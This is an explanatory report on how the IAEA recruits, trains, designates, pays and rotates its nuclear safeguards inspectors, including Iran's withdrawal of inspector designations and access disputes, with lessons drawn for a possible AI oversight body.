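# How the IAEA recruits, trains and rotates its safeguards inspectors, and what an AI oversight body could copy

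## What IAEA inspectors do and who employs them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. States founded it in 1957 to spread the civilian uses of nuclear energy and to make sure that its help was not used to make weapons. It now has 180 member states. A 35-member Board of Governors and a General Conference of all members set its programme and budget, and a Director General, currently Rafael Grossi, runs the staff. The IAEA is best known for safeguards, which are the inspections, measurements and record checks it uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. About 275 inspectors do this work in the field.

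The material is mainly uranium and plutonium, which are used in both reactor fuel and bombs. A plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for a weapon. A country with a civilian nuclear programme may therefore have much of what it would need to build a bomb, and its neighbours want evidence that it isn't doing so. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards as part of their promise not to acquire any. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* is the model text for their agreements and covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. By mid-2025, according to an IAEA report to the General Conference, 191 states had a safeguards agreement of some kind in force.

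An inspector's right to enter a nuclear plant comes from these agreements. The Statute of the IAEA, its founding treaty, grants access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves nuclear material, but only as far as the particular arrangement with the state requires. Agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty are narrower in practice, and a 1989 IAEA paper describes them as resting on checks at certain strategic points in the fuel cycle. In 1991 the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq showed the weakness of checking only what a state had declared. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states may choose to sign. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, it gives inspectors short-notice inspections, access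 to any declared location connected with the fuel cycle, and the right to take environmental samples anywhere.

States keep some control over inspections. They may send officials to escort the inspectors, provided the escorts don't slow them down, and under the IAEA's model agreement they can object to a particular inspector. They can also breach their obligations and refuse inspectors entry, which no amount of skill on the inspectors' part can make up for. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported in November that Iran had not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025.

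### One inspector's work

Inspectors, analysts and technical specialists plan the year's checks for each country together. Before visiting a power station that stores spent fuel in a pond, for example, an inspector reads the state's declarations about the facility's design, the material it holds, and what has come in and gone out. The inspector also reads the results of earlier visits, to know what should be in the building, and then collects equipment from a stock of more than 100 types.

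The IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022), an issue of the agency's magazine, describes an inspection day. Between two and ten inspectors travel together, often including someone who knows the site. The drive may take hours. They then spend about half an hour clearing security, meet the operator and the state's representatives, and review the accounts.

This part of the job resembles a financial audit. The opening stock of nuclear material, plus receipts, minus shipments and losses, should equal what is physically there. The inspector compares the plant's accounting and operating records with the reports the government has sent to the IAEA. A mismatch can come from a clerical error, the limits of measurement or a diversion of material, and the inspector can't tell which from the records alone.

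In the afternoon the inspectors leave their watches, phones and keys behind, put on protective clothing and radiation dosimeters, and work for four to six hours while carrying up to 15 kilograms of equipment. At the spent fuel pond they stand on a bridge and count fuel assemblies through a camera that picks up the faint blue Cherenkov glow from the fuel. One inspector identifies the assemblies while a colleague checks them against the declared list. If something is unclear, they can ask the operator to move an assembly. Elsewhere they use a hand-held gamma-ray detector to identify radioactive materials or measure how far uranium has been enriched.

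Inspectors take small samples of nuclear material for laboratory analysis to check the accounts, typically grams of uranium or far smaller amounts of plutonium. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths 10 centimetres square to collect dust that may reveal undeclared activities. The IAEA can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material on a cloth, so contamination is a serious worry. To guard against it, inspectors swipe their own clothes first and work in pairs, with one touching the dirty cloths and the other handling the clean equipment. The samples go out under a code to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, or to one of 16 outside laboratories, which handled about 80 per cent of the environmental samples in 2021.

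Cameras and seals monitor facilities during the months when no inspector is present, and inspectors spend part of most visits servicing them. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container or hatch since the last inspection. To check a traditional metal seal, the inspector cuts the wire and takes the whole seal back to Vienna. Inspectors can photograph a newer type on the spot and compare the picture with a reference image. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, during nearly 3,000 field verifications.

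In the evening the team goes over the day with the plant's staff, and the coordinating inspector assigns each colleague part of the report. Back in the office, the inspector evaluates the results and notes what to follow up on the next visit.

Inspectors spend less than half of their working time in the field. In 2021, about 280 inspectors spent a total of just over 14,600 days in the field, or about 52 days each. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), a vacancy notice, describes some of their other work. Inspectors review surveillance footage and data that instruments send in remotely. An inspector may also be the officer for a particular facility, who keeps its technical file in order, or the officer for a whole country, who coordinates the evaluation of that state.

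A State Evaluation Group of inspectors, analysts and other specialists combines the separate findings and checks whether everything the IAEA knows about a country fits what the country has declared. The evidence includes inspection reports, laboratory results, satellite images and scientific literature. The IAEA (2014) calls its approach the State-level concept, meaning that it considers a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, within the scope of the safeguards agreement, instead of checking each plant in isolation.

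The groups' findings feed an annual report to the Board. For 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency reached its "broader conclusion" for 75 states. This conclusion, its strongest finding, is that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The agency was still evaluating another 63 states with the necessary agreements, and it could reach no conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. An inspector can learn to check a seal fairly quickly, but presumably needs much longer to know a country's nuclear programme well enough to notice an odd declaration. This matters when an employer decides how long to keep people.

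### The department behind the inspector

Inspectors belong to the Department of Safeguards, which has around 870 staff from nearly 100 countries. About a third of the staff are inspectors, and the rest analyse samples, build equipment, run databases or work out inspection methods. The IAEA's *Department of Safeguards* page lists nine units, the first four of which carry out and evaluate inspections.

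| Unit | Work |
|---|---|
| Division of Operations A | Safeguards in East Asia and Australasia |
| Division of Operations B | Safeguards in the Americas, Africa, the Middle East, South Asia and some European states outside the EU |
| Division of Operations C | Safeguards in Europe, Russia and Central Asia |
| Office for Verification in Iran | Safeguards in Iran |
| Division of Concepts and Planning | Inspection methods, policy, strategic planning and research coordination |
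| Division of Information Management | Analysis of state declarations, material balances, satellite images and open literature |
| Division of Technical and Scientific Services | Development, installation and upkeep of equipment; inspection logistics |
| Office of Safeguards Analytical Services | Analysis of nuclear material and environmental samples |
| Office of Information and Communications Systems | The department's computer systems |

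Iran is the only country with its own office, but that office's work still depends on events outside the department. The IAEA (2026) told its Board in June that it had stopped all field verification in Iran in February because of the military conflict, and had since carried out only a routine inspection at the Bushehr power plant.

The Division of Concepts and Planning also manages the Member State Support Programmes, through which governments give the department money, equipment, training or experts. Most inspectors work from Vienna, but the IAEA can post them to regional offices in Tokyo and Toronto, closer to the large nuclear industries of Japan and Canada.

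### Grades and contracts

The IAEA recruits its inspectors internationally and places them on the Professional scale common to United Nations organisations, which runs from P1 to P5. According to the IAEA's *Professional staff* page, P1 and P2 are junior grades, while P3 staff are responsible for specific parts of the programme. P4 and P5 staff either manage a unit or section or specialise in a narrow field. Directors, who are on a separate D scale, run the divisions. New inspectors usually enter at P3, and senior inspectors are P5.

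Few of the IAEA's professional staff are in junior grades. The agency's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) counted 1,136 regular Professional staff across the whole agency in June 2025, and only 78 of them were in the two lowest grades, P1 and P2. Another 344 were at P3, 420 at P4 and 238 at P5. The agency mostly hires people who have already learned their profession elsewhere.

The IAEA hires inspectors on fixed-term appointments. The first usually lasts three years and the IAEA may extend it, but total service normally stops at seven years. The agency calls this its rotation policy, although staff leave the organisation rather than move to another post. In exceptional cases, a long-term appointment lets someone stay longer.

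### What the Statute requires

These arrangements go back to Article VII of the Statute, which requires that the agency's "permanent staff shall be kept to a minimum". This is an unusual rule for an organisation that depends on technical expertise. The article doesn't specify a number of years, so the seven-year figure is a policy choice. An AI oversight body could adopt the principle with a different number, or keep a larger permanent core for the jobs that need one.

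Article VII also makes "the highest standards of efficiency, technical competence, and integrity" the paramount consideration in choosing staff. Subject to that, the agency must pay due regard to members' contributions and to recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible. On paper, then, nationality matters among people who already meet the standard.

Governments do watch closely where staff come from, however. The IAEA's 2025 staffing report compares each region's number of staff with its share of the regular budget, and by that measure the Far East was short by 52 people and North America by 31. The General Conference also keeps asking for more staff from developing countries, and only 108 of the 180 member states had a national in a regular Professional post. No hiring round can meet all of these demands at once, but the Statute gives the Director General a rule for which to put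 first.

IAEA staff are international civil servants, whatever their nationality. Article VII forbids them to seek or receive instructions from any source outside the agency, or to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn on duty. Under the IAEA's Staff Regulations, each of them makes an oath or declaration on joining. Every member state also undertakes not to try to influence the staff in their work.

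People still disagree about how far such a promise can justify an appointment. In November 2026 Grossi chose Alexey Ferapontov, the deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator, to lead the Department of Nuclear Energy, which is separate from Safeguards. Ukraine had already sanctioned Ferapontov over Russian efforts to legitimise the seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. In a joint statement on 24 November, Ukraine's foreign and energy ministries demanded that Grossi reverse the appointment, arguing that it was incompatible with the Statute's requirements of professional integrity and independence. Digges (2026), in *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry*, reports that Grossi defended the choice by saying that international civil servants must act independently of their governments.

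The two arguments partly address different questions, since Grossi's is about how officials must behave in the job and Ukraine's is about who should get it. A rule against taking instructions helps with the first problem but does little for the second. Inspectors present a milder version of the same difficulty, because many come to Vienna from nuclear organisations in their own countries.

Like the IAEA, a public body that inspects the developers of advanced AI would have to decide where to find people who understand the technology, how to train them, how long to keep them, and how to make them independent of former employers and governments. Which of the IAEA's practices would suit such a body, and which would deprive it of the expertise it needs?

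## How many inspectors there are and how many a state will admit

The figure of about 275 inspectors dates from October 2022. According to the IAEA Bulletin, it covers a core group that the agency regularly sends out to do on-site checks. A few more or fewer inspectors would not change much in what follows.

Borchers, in *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*, gives a higher figure of 350 inspectors worldwide without explaining whom he counts. He may be counting everyone who is legally an inspector, meaning any IAEA official whom the Board of Governors has approved for the job, which can include managers and technical specialists who rarely travel. In that case, about 275 of the 350 inspect regularly. The figure could also just be imprecise, since Borchers describes the inspectors' job as monitoring uranium enrichment, which is only part of it. The figure of 275 is better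 for judging how much work the agency can do, but 870 is the right one to compare with an AI institute that publishes only its total staff, because it includes the analysts and technicians inspectors depend on.

### Slow growth since the 1960s

The IAEA began inspecting in the early 1960s, at first mostly small research reactors. In August 1967 it carried out its first inspection of the processing of spent fuel from a power reactor, at a plant in West Valley, New York. The first agreement covering all of a state's nuclear material came into force in 1972. As such agreements spread to the big industrial countries, the inspectorate grew to roughly 200 people by about 1990.

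It has grown by less than 40 per cent since then, although the job has changed a great deal. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the agency had to look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones. It also took on work in South Africa, which had dismantled its nuclear weapons, and in the non-Russian successor states of the Soviet Union, some of which had large nuclear industries.

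The number of places to inspect has hardly changed in recent years. The IAEA reported more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in both 2022 and 2024. The number of states under safeguards is rising slowly, from 189 in 2023 to 190 in 2024, and Madden's *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* gives 192 for 2026. The amount of nuclear material is also rising, and Massimo Aparo, the head of the Department of Safeguards, told the IAEA's website that "our workload will only keep growing".

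More material doesn't require proportionally more inspectors, however. Power reactors discharge spent fuel every year or two, and most of it then sits in ponds or dry casks, monitored largely by seals and cameras. A new enrichment plant or a country's first nuclear programme adds far more work per tonne of material than old fuel does.

About half of the states need very few visits. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists 99 states with a small quantities protocol, which simplifies safeguards for countries with little or no nuclear material. Thirteen of those still had the original 1974 version, which suspends the agency's right to carry out any verification there. Saudi Arabia, which has nuclear ambitions, gave up its small quantities protocol in 2024, so the ordinary inspection rules of its safeguards agreement now apply.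 The IAEA still lacks the wider access there that an Additional Protocol would give it. The Saudi change probably matters more to the inspectors than several new agreements with states that have no reactors.

### What the averages hide

Inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023 and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That averages about 51 days and 11 activities per person for 275 people.

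The average of 51 days per inspector is fair, but the average of 11 activities is too low. Inspectors travel in teams of two to ten, so each activity occupies several people. If the average team has three members, 3,000 activities require 9,000 individual assignments, or about 33 per inspector. The table gives this figure for some possible team sizes, since the published totals don't include the average team size.

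| Average team size | Activities per inspector per year | Days per person on each activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the naive calculation) | 11 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 22 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 33 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 44 | 1.2 |

The last column also shows that if an activity takes each person at least a full day, the average team can't be larger than four or five, and teams of ten must be unusual. A calendar day may also include travel or rest, which would make the time inside the plant even shorter.

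Individual inspectors also differ widely from the average, because the IAEA checks more often and more intensively where a state could move fastest towards a weapon and where materials are more sensitive. An inspector assigned to an enrichment plant will therefore have a very different year from a colleague who covers research reactors in a dozen countries. For each country, a State Evaluation Group works out the possible routes to weapons material, such as diverting declared plutonium or building a secret enrichment plant, and estimates how long each would take. Routes of two years or less count as near term, two to five years as medium term, and anything longer as long term.

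A full-time employee works roughly 220 days a year after weekends, holidays and leave, so 51 days in the field are less than a quarter of that. Inspectors spend much of the rest in evaluation groups, which analyse the routes, choose the checks for each state and write an annual plan. Several levels of managers then review the overall approach. In the year to June 2025 the groups produced new approaches for three states and revised those for another 12. Inspectors also prepare for their trips, write them up, consult national authorities and train.

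Inspectors need the other 170 days for evaluation. If the agency doubled their time in the field, somebody else would have to do the evaluation or the agency would do less of it, and inspection reports are of little use if nobody compares them. An AI oversight body would face the same problem if it set a target for the number of tests or site visits per employee.

### Budgets and empty posts

The IAEA pays for inspections from its regular budget, to which all member states contribute. For new equipment and methods, it depends heavily on voluntary money and in-kind help from governments. Outside money can therefore pay for equipment more easily than for inspectors. In the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), a strategy paper published in January, the Department of Safeguards describes a growing workload and strained budgets, and asks for outside support for 17 top-priority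 capabilities.

The IAEA's regular budget has been flat, and staff told Di Sario (2026), in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, that inflation had reduced it in real terms, although the agency had escaped the sharp cuts that hit other international organisations. Jacek Bylica-Kosmalski, Grossi's chief of cabinet, complained of a trend "that everything should come cheap", citing inspectors who fly ten hours in economy class and then go straight to inspect a nuclear facility.

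*IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019), a study for Sweden's nuclear regulator, identifies chronic underfunding and the rotation policy as the two main administrative challenges for safeguards.

According to the IAEA's staffing report, 199 of the agency's 1,335 regular posts at Professional level and above (15 per cent) were vacant on 1 June 2025, up from 144 of 1,334 (11 per cent) two years earlier. The agency attributed the increase to budget constraints, which had led it to delay hiring for a number of positions. There was no shortage of applicants, since the average vacancy drew 142.

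Between the two dates 249 people left and the agency made 175 appointments, a net loss of 74. The number of filled posts fell by only 54, so the two sets of figures must reflect different ways of counting some moves. Over the same two years the IAEA gained four member states and one regular post.

These figures cover the whole agency, including its work on nuclear power, medicine and agriculture, so the share of inspector posts that were empty may not have been 15 per cent. But inspectors are paid from the same regular budget, and a manager who needs to save money quickly will find it easier to leave a post empty than to dismiss someone.

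Consultants can fill only part of the gap. The number of consultants on the regular budget rose from 248 to 280 over the two years, and they can analyse data in Vienna. But they are not staff members, and the agreements with states provide for inspection by IAEA officials, so consultants presumably can't replace inspectors at a plant.

To find savings elsewhere, the department wants to use AI for some of its analysis, simplify its internal procedures, and track casks of nuclear material in transit without sending an inspector along. It has also revised its method for planning the checks in each state, requiring the new plans to stay within existing resources. In almost all the states where it has applied the revised method, the expected number of field activities has stayed level or fallen.

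That is probably due partly to better targeting and partly to a budget that determined the outcome in advance. The IAEA says it can concentrate on the most sensitive materials while keeping enough coverage of the rest by using more random selection and better technology. Outsiders can't easily check this because the plans for individual states are confidential.

Some of the new work will be hard to absorb in this way. The department expects small modular reactors, floating power plants and nuclear-powered ships, and it still has to develop some of the methods for safeguarding them. To pay for innovation, it is considering a fund that could accept money, services or equipment from private companies. The regular budget would still cover core inspections, which seems wise because an inspectorate that needed gifts from industry to pay its inspectors would have trouble looking independent.

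### How a state accepts an inspector

Before the IAEA can send an inspector to a state, the state has to accept that person through a procedure called designation. About 275 inspectors and 190 states make more than 50,000 possible pairings, though the agency needs only a fraction of them because its inspectors work in regional divisions. The IAEA's model agreement for states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets out the procedure as follows.

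1. The Board approves an IAEA official as a safeguards inspector.
2. The Director General writes to the state with the official's name, qualifications, nationality and grade.
3. The state has 30 days to reply whether it accepts.
4. If it does, the Director General designates the official as an inspector for that state. If it objects, the agency must propose someone else.
5. The state grants a visa, where one is necessary, as quickly as possible.

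Under paragraph 9 of the model agreement, a state can object to an inspector when the agency proposes one "or at any other time after a designation has been made", and it need not give a reason. The only check is that, if repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer them to the Board "with a view to appropriate action".

A government that doesn't answer also gets no new inspectors, because under this procedure the Director General may designate only those whom the state has accepted. If each existing inspector serves seven years and departures are evenly spread, the list loses about a seventh of its names every year without the state having refused anybody.

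The Additional Protocol reverses the default, so an inspector's designation takes effect unless the state rejects it within three months of the Director General's notice that the Board has approved the inspector. The protocol is also stricter about visas. A state must issue a multiple-entry visa, valid for at least a year, within a month of a request. An inspector who had to apply for a new visa before each trip would give the state advance warning of short-notice inspections. By mid-2025, 144 states had a protocol in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. Even under the protocol, a state can ask the IAEA at any time to withdraw an inspector.

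States can reject individual inspectors because they were unlikely to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive industrial sites without some control over who came. Fear of spying is reasonable. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used a UN inspection commission in Iraq, separate from the IAEA, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. A state may also have an ordinary reason to object, such as a past dispute with the inspector or a conflict of interest.

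The same clause also lets a state remove an inspector for being too good at the job. Since the state owes no explanation, the agency often can't prove whether that was the reason. A national AI oversight body could avoid this problem, because a domestic law can oblige a company to admit whichever inspector the body sends. An international body would have to negotiate with governments, which would probably ask for a similar veto.

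### Iran removes experienced inspectors

Iran used the veto long before 2023. In January 2007, after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on it, Iran refused entry to 38 inspectors. In 2010 it barred two more, whom it accused of false reporting.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to raise the number of designated inspectors to between 130 and 150. That was about half of the IAEA's inspectorate, although far fewer would be in Iran at any one time. Iran also agreed to generally accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which still excluded Americans. It applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from January 2016, but according to the IAEA (2025) it stopped in February 2021.

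On 16 September 2023 Grossi announced that Iran had withdrawn the designation of several inspectors, shortly after withdrawing another's. He described them as among the agency's most experienced experts, with unique knowledge of enrichment technology. Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors designated for the country. Grossi accepted that Iran's safeguards agreement formally permitted this, but condemned the step as disproportionate and unprecedented.

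Iran's foreign ministry presented the decision as a response to the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which it accused of misusing the IAEA's Board for political ends. The four countries had just led a statement at the Board calling on Iran to cooperate. Iran could correctly say that it was exercising a right and that many designated inspectors remained.

Both sides had a point about the numbers. Iran removed far more inspectors in 2007 than in 2023, but the few it removed in 2023 understood how centrifuges are connected and could notice when the piping had changed. The agency could propose replacements with the right degrees, but they would not have spent years in Iran's centrifuge halls.

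The agreement's remedy was slow and weak. Grossi asked Iran to reconsider, and in June 2024 the Board called on Iran to reverse the decision. When Grossi visited Tehran that November, Iran agreed to consider four additional experienced inspectors, but by February 2025 it had decided not to accept them.

### Iran since the attacks of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Israel began bombing Iran on the day of the planned visit, which never took place. The United States later joined the attacks, which lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran for their safety.

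Iran's parliament then passed a law restricting cooperation with the IAEA. In July the government suspended inspections and banned inspectors from the country, saying the IAEA had failed to condemn the strikes. Nuclear Engineering International reported that some inspectors returned about two months later. Foreign Minister Abbas Araqchi assured members of parliament that they had come only to oversee refuelling at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

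Access widened for a while. Grossi and Araqchi agreed in Cairo on 9 September on practical steps for resuming inspections, and on 19 November Grossi told the Board that inspectors had visited many of the facilities the attacks had not hit. They had not visited any of the bombed ones. The next day the Board passed a resolution demanding full compliance. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* gives the vote as 19 in favour and 3 against, with 12 abstentions. Iran responded by declaring the Cairo agreement void.

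A second war broke out on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA's field work in Iran stopped completely until the inspection at Bushehr around the start of June. Hopes rose again that month, as inspections were a key part of an interim deal between the United States and Iran, and Grossi signalled that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites. DW's *Can inspectors return to Iran's nuclear sites?* (2026), published on 3 July, quotes him as saying that inspections were "going to happen", but he gave no timeline.

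Inspections of the damaged sites haven't happened. In August Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, set a new condition for them, an approved protocol for inspections under wartime conditions (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). In October Grossi asked for immediate access at the UN Security Council and said Iran was legally obliged to grant it.

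Iran's position hardened further in November. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report in which Iran refuses even to discuss a resumption while the American president threatens new attacks on its nuclear facilities. Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep its information confidential. It told the agency that it remained committed to resuming full safeguards once legal and actual conditions allowed.

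The fear of attack is hard to dismiss, since Iran has been bombed in two successive years. But Iran's legal case is weak. The Western governments on the Board hold that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran can't suspend it. The IAEA has suggested technical and gradual measures for the inspectors' return. Murphy reports that the four Western powers told the Board on 19 November there was "no current technical reason" to keep inspectors away from the damaged facilities.

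In the latest quarter, inspectors in Iran visited only Bushehr, from 12 to 15 September. The reactor there runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, far below weapons grade, so it is among the plants that worry them least. They have not verified 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since June 2025. The IAEA also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is, or whether it contains any nuclear material.

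Grossi told the Board in June that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about the material at the bombed sites. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record from cameras, seals and visits that allows inspectors to be sure no material has moved since they last counted it. Reviewing old footage can't restore it, so inspectors will have to find the material, measure it again and try to reconstruct what happened in between.

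When the sites reopen to inspectors, the agency will need people who remember what was inside, but some of them will have left. An inspector who joined in the summer of 2019 and served the usual seven years would have left by now, after being shut out of the sites for the last part of that term. Having more staff in Vienna would not have given the agency access.

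## How inspectors are recruited from national nuclear organisations

The IAEA takes on new inspectors in yearly batches. An early notice was for a group starting training in February or March 2024, and the IAEA advertised again that spring for a group starting in the same months of 2025. Each notice covered several posts in the three operations divisions and the Office for Verification in Iran, so candidates may not know when they apply which countries they will inspect.

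### From the notice to the first day

On 23 April 2025 the IAEA advertised for the P3 inspectors who would start in 2026. Candidates needed at least a bachelor's degree in physics, chemistry, engineering, information analysis or international relations, with a specialisation relevant to nuclear technology. They also needed excellent English, experience of writing analytical reports, some knowledge of the nuclear fuel cycle, and at least five years of relevant work, preferably in the nuclear field. Experience inside a nuclear facility was desirable but not required, so on paper a graduate in international relations who had spent five years analysing nuclear programmes could qualify.

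| Date | Step | Time since the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | The IAEA publishes the notice | |
| 11 June 2025 | Applications close | 7 weeks |
| March 2026 | The six-month training programme begins | 10 months |
| August 2026 | The training programme ends | 16 months |

On this timetable, training ends about 16 months after the advertisement. It takes up a sixth of the 36-month contract.

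The IAEA says it takes six to nine months after the application deadline to process an average vacancy. It checks that each candidate's degree comes from an accredited university, verifies past employment and takes up references, though if a candidate has objected to contact with their current employer, it won't make contact without permission. For senior inspectors, the IAEA may also set an assessment exercise and then interview candidates about their competencies. Successful candidates need a satisfactory medical report, because they may work near radioactive material. Then they have to leave their jobs and move, usually to Vienna.

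A yearly intake makes it hard to replace someone who leaves unexpectedly. If an inspector resigns in July, just after the deadline, and the agency waits for the next spring's notice, the successor will finish training a little over two years after the resignation. The 2025 notice allows the agency to keep a roster of approved candidates from earlier rounds, which can shorten the wait, but those candidates still have to train first.

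The number of applications is a poor guide to how many people could do the job. In October 2008 Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government research centre, held a workshop on getting more Americans into the IAEA's Department of Safeguards. An IAEA manager told the workshop that an average of 200 people a year applied to be P3 inspectors between 2005 and 2008 (Pepper, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2008, *Next Generation Safeguards Initiative Workshop on Enhanced Recruiting for International Safeguards*). Each year the agency found about 25 of them qualified enough to interview, and about 11 of those turned out to be well qualified. It couldn't fill all its inspector posts in any of those years.

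These figures are old, and the share of qualified applicants was already rising at the time. The minimum experience for P3 has since risen from four years to five. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat the 142 applications that the agency's average Professional vacancy attracted between 2023 and 2025 as a count of qualified candidates.

Some inspectors join above P3. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector(P4)* (2025) advertised multiple P4 posts, with a deadline one day after the P3 deadline. P5 candidates need ten years in nuclear research, industry or facilities, and extensive experience of inspections, including access visits under the Additional Protocol. Few people could get that inspection experience without working for the IAEA or for a national authority that receives its inspectors, so the agency presumably fills many of its senior posts with people it already knows.

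### What the job pays

In 2026 the IAEA's *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)*, a vacancy notice for an inspector who analyses nuclear samples in a laboratory, offered a net base salary starting at $71,335 a year, plus a post adjustment of $35,382 for the local cost of living. The total of $106,717 is free of income tax, but the agency deducts pension and health insurance contributions. A senior inspector at grade P5 starts at $156,914 on the same basis. Staff also get six weeks' annual leave, a rent subsidy, and help with moving costs and their children's education.

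The IAEA has little freedom to pay more for a scarce skill. According to its *Conditions of employment for professional staff*, the International Civil Service Commission, a UN-wide body, sets salaries. The pay scale is the same for all nationalities, so an offer that looks modest to a physicist at an American laboratory may be several times what an engineer earns in a poorer country.

According to Pepper and colleagues, many American candidates thought the pay was too low, although the Brookhaven office knew of recruits who had taken an apparent pay cut and lived comfortably in Vienna. Part of the problem was that outsiders found the pay package very hard to understand. It depended on family size, and its dollar value changed with the exchange rate.

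Many at the workshop saw the biggest obstacle as the likelihood that an inspector's spouse would have to stop working. The IAEA did not help spouses find jobs, and Austria had few openings for them. A household with two American salaries could lose one for as long as seven years, and a somewhat higher salary for the inspector would not make up for the lost income.

Competition for nuclear specialists may get worse. Trevor Findlay, a safeguards scholar at the University of Melbourne, told Logan Mintz of the Nuclear Threat Initiative that an expanding nuclear industry would draw talent away from the IAEA.

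### Where candidates learn the work

Universities teach nuclear physics and engineering, but hardly any graduates know how to verify a country's plutonium stocks. People learn the skills for this work in four main kinds of national organisation. Government laboratories develop the instruments that measure nuclear material, and some of them handle plutonium themselves. The operators of reactors and fuel plants know how material moves through a building and how staff record it. National regulators already inspect those plants, mainly for safety and security. The fourth kind is the state office that keeps a country's nuclear accounts, which every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must have. Its officials prepare the reports that IAEA inspectors check, and they often accompany the inspectors on visits, so they already know how inspections work from the inspected state's side.

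There seems to be no public count of how many inspectors come from each. The IAEA's 2025 staffing report breaks down Professional staff by nationality and grade but not by former employer, and it doesn't separate inspectors from the rest of the agency. The IAEA manager at the 2008 workshop gave a rough description, saying that most of the Department of Safeguards' specialists had experience in nuclear engineering or nuclear physics. Chemists, statisticians, electrical engineers and information analysts made up much of the remainder.

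According to the workshop report, American candidates historically came from the national laboratories, and often only from the small groups there that already worked on international safeguards. The participants suggested recruiting more widely, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, and from the power industry, universities and the armed forces. Military personnel often had experience of reactors or on-site inspections, were used to living abroad, and could retire young with a pension.

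Some of the laboratories required staff to resign before taking an IAEA post, and a few discouraged such moves because they saw the agency as a competitor or thought its work had little value. Most staff who left also had to give up their security clearance, the government's permission to see secret information, and getting it back could take one or two years. For this reason, some people decided not to apply and others turned down IAEA job offers. A US Senate bill of September 2008 included a provision to keep these clearances active.

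An inspectorate that relies on mid-career specialists therefore depends on how their employers treat staff who leave to join it. The IAEA can advertise widely, but it can't guarantee that recruits will have a job to return to.

### Posts and training that governments support

Some member states also pay for their young graduates to work at the IAEA for a limited time as Junior Professional Officers, before they could win a regular post in open competition. Sixteen states have such arrangements, and they funded 57 officers across the whole agency between June 2023 and June 2025. Most of these states are wealthy, but China, Russia and Saudi Arabia are also among them.

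The American scheme in the Department of Safeguards developed from an internship programme that began in 2002. Its officers stay for one or two years and do technical work such as analysing satellite images, building databases and testing equipment, which frees regular staff for harder tasks. They leave with IAEA experience but may have less than the five years of experience required for a P3 inspector post.

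Cost-free experts are usually more experienced. They are specialists who work at the IAEA while a member state pays the cost. Governments provide many of them through their Member State Support Programmes. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence Engineer*, a job description that Brookhaven circulated, shows the kind of skill the department seeks in this way. The engineer would adapt large language models to run on the department's own computers, and needs at least five years of experience with AI systems. The post is graded P3 but funded from outside the regular budget. The form also marks it as not subject to "GD", presumably geographical distribution, which would let the agency choose the best engineer without considering the balance of nationalities.

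Short assignments also let IAEA managers and potential recruits get to know each other. The participants at Brookhaven thought that managers were more likely to pick someone they had worked with than a stranger with a good CV, so they recommended placing Americans as consultants and perhaps as cost-free experts. Some objected that governments shouldn't treat cost-free posts merely as a way into regular ones, since the work mattered in itself.

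The International Safeguards Project Office, the Brookhaven office that organised the workshop, helps recruit staff for the Department of Safeguards. It runs the US support programme, advertises vacancies, helps people apply and tracks their applications. For years it looked for candidates mainly at meetings of nuclear professionals. Around 1999 it began visiting career fairs for electrical engineers, women engineers and military personnel. The office considered its most effective methods to be these fairs, its programmes for young people and having current or former IAEA staff on recruiting trips.

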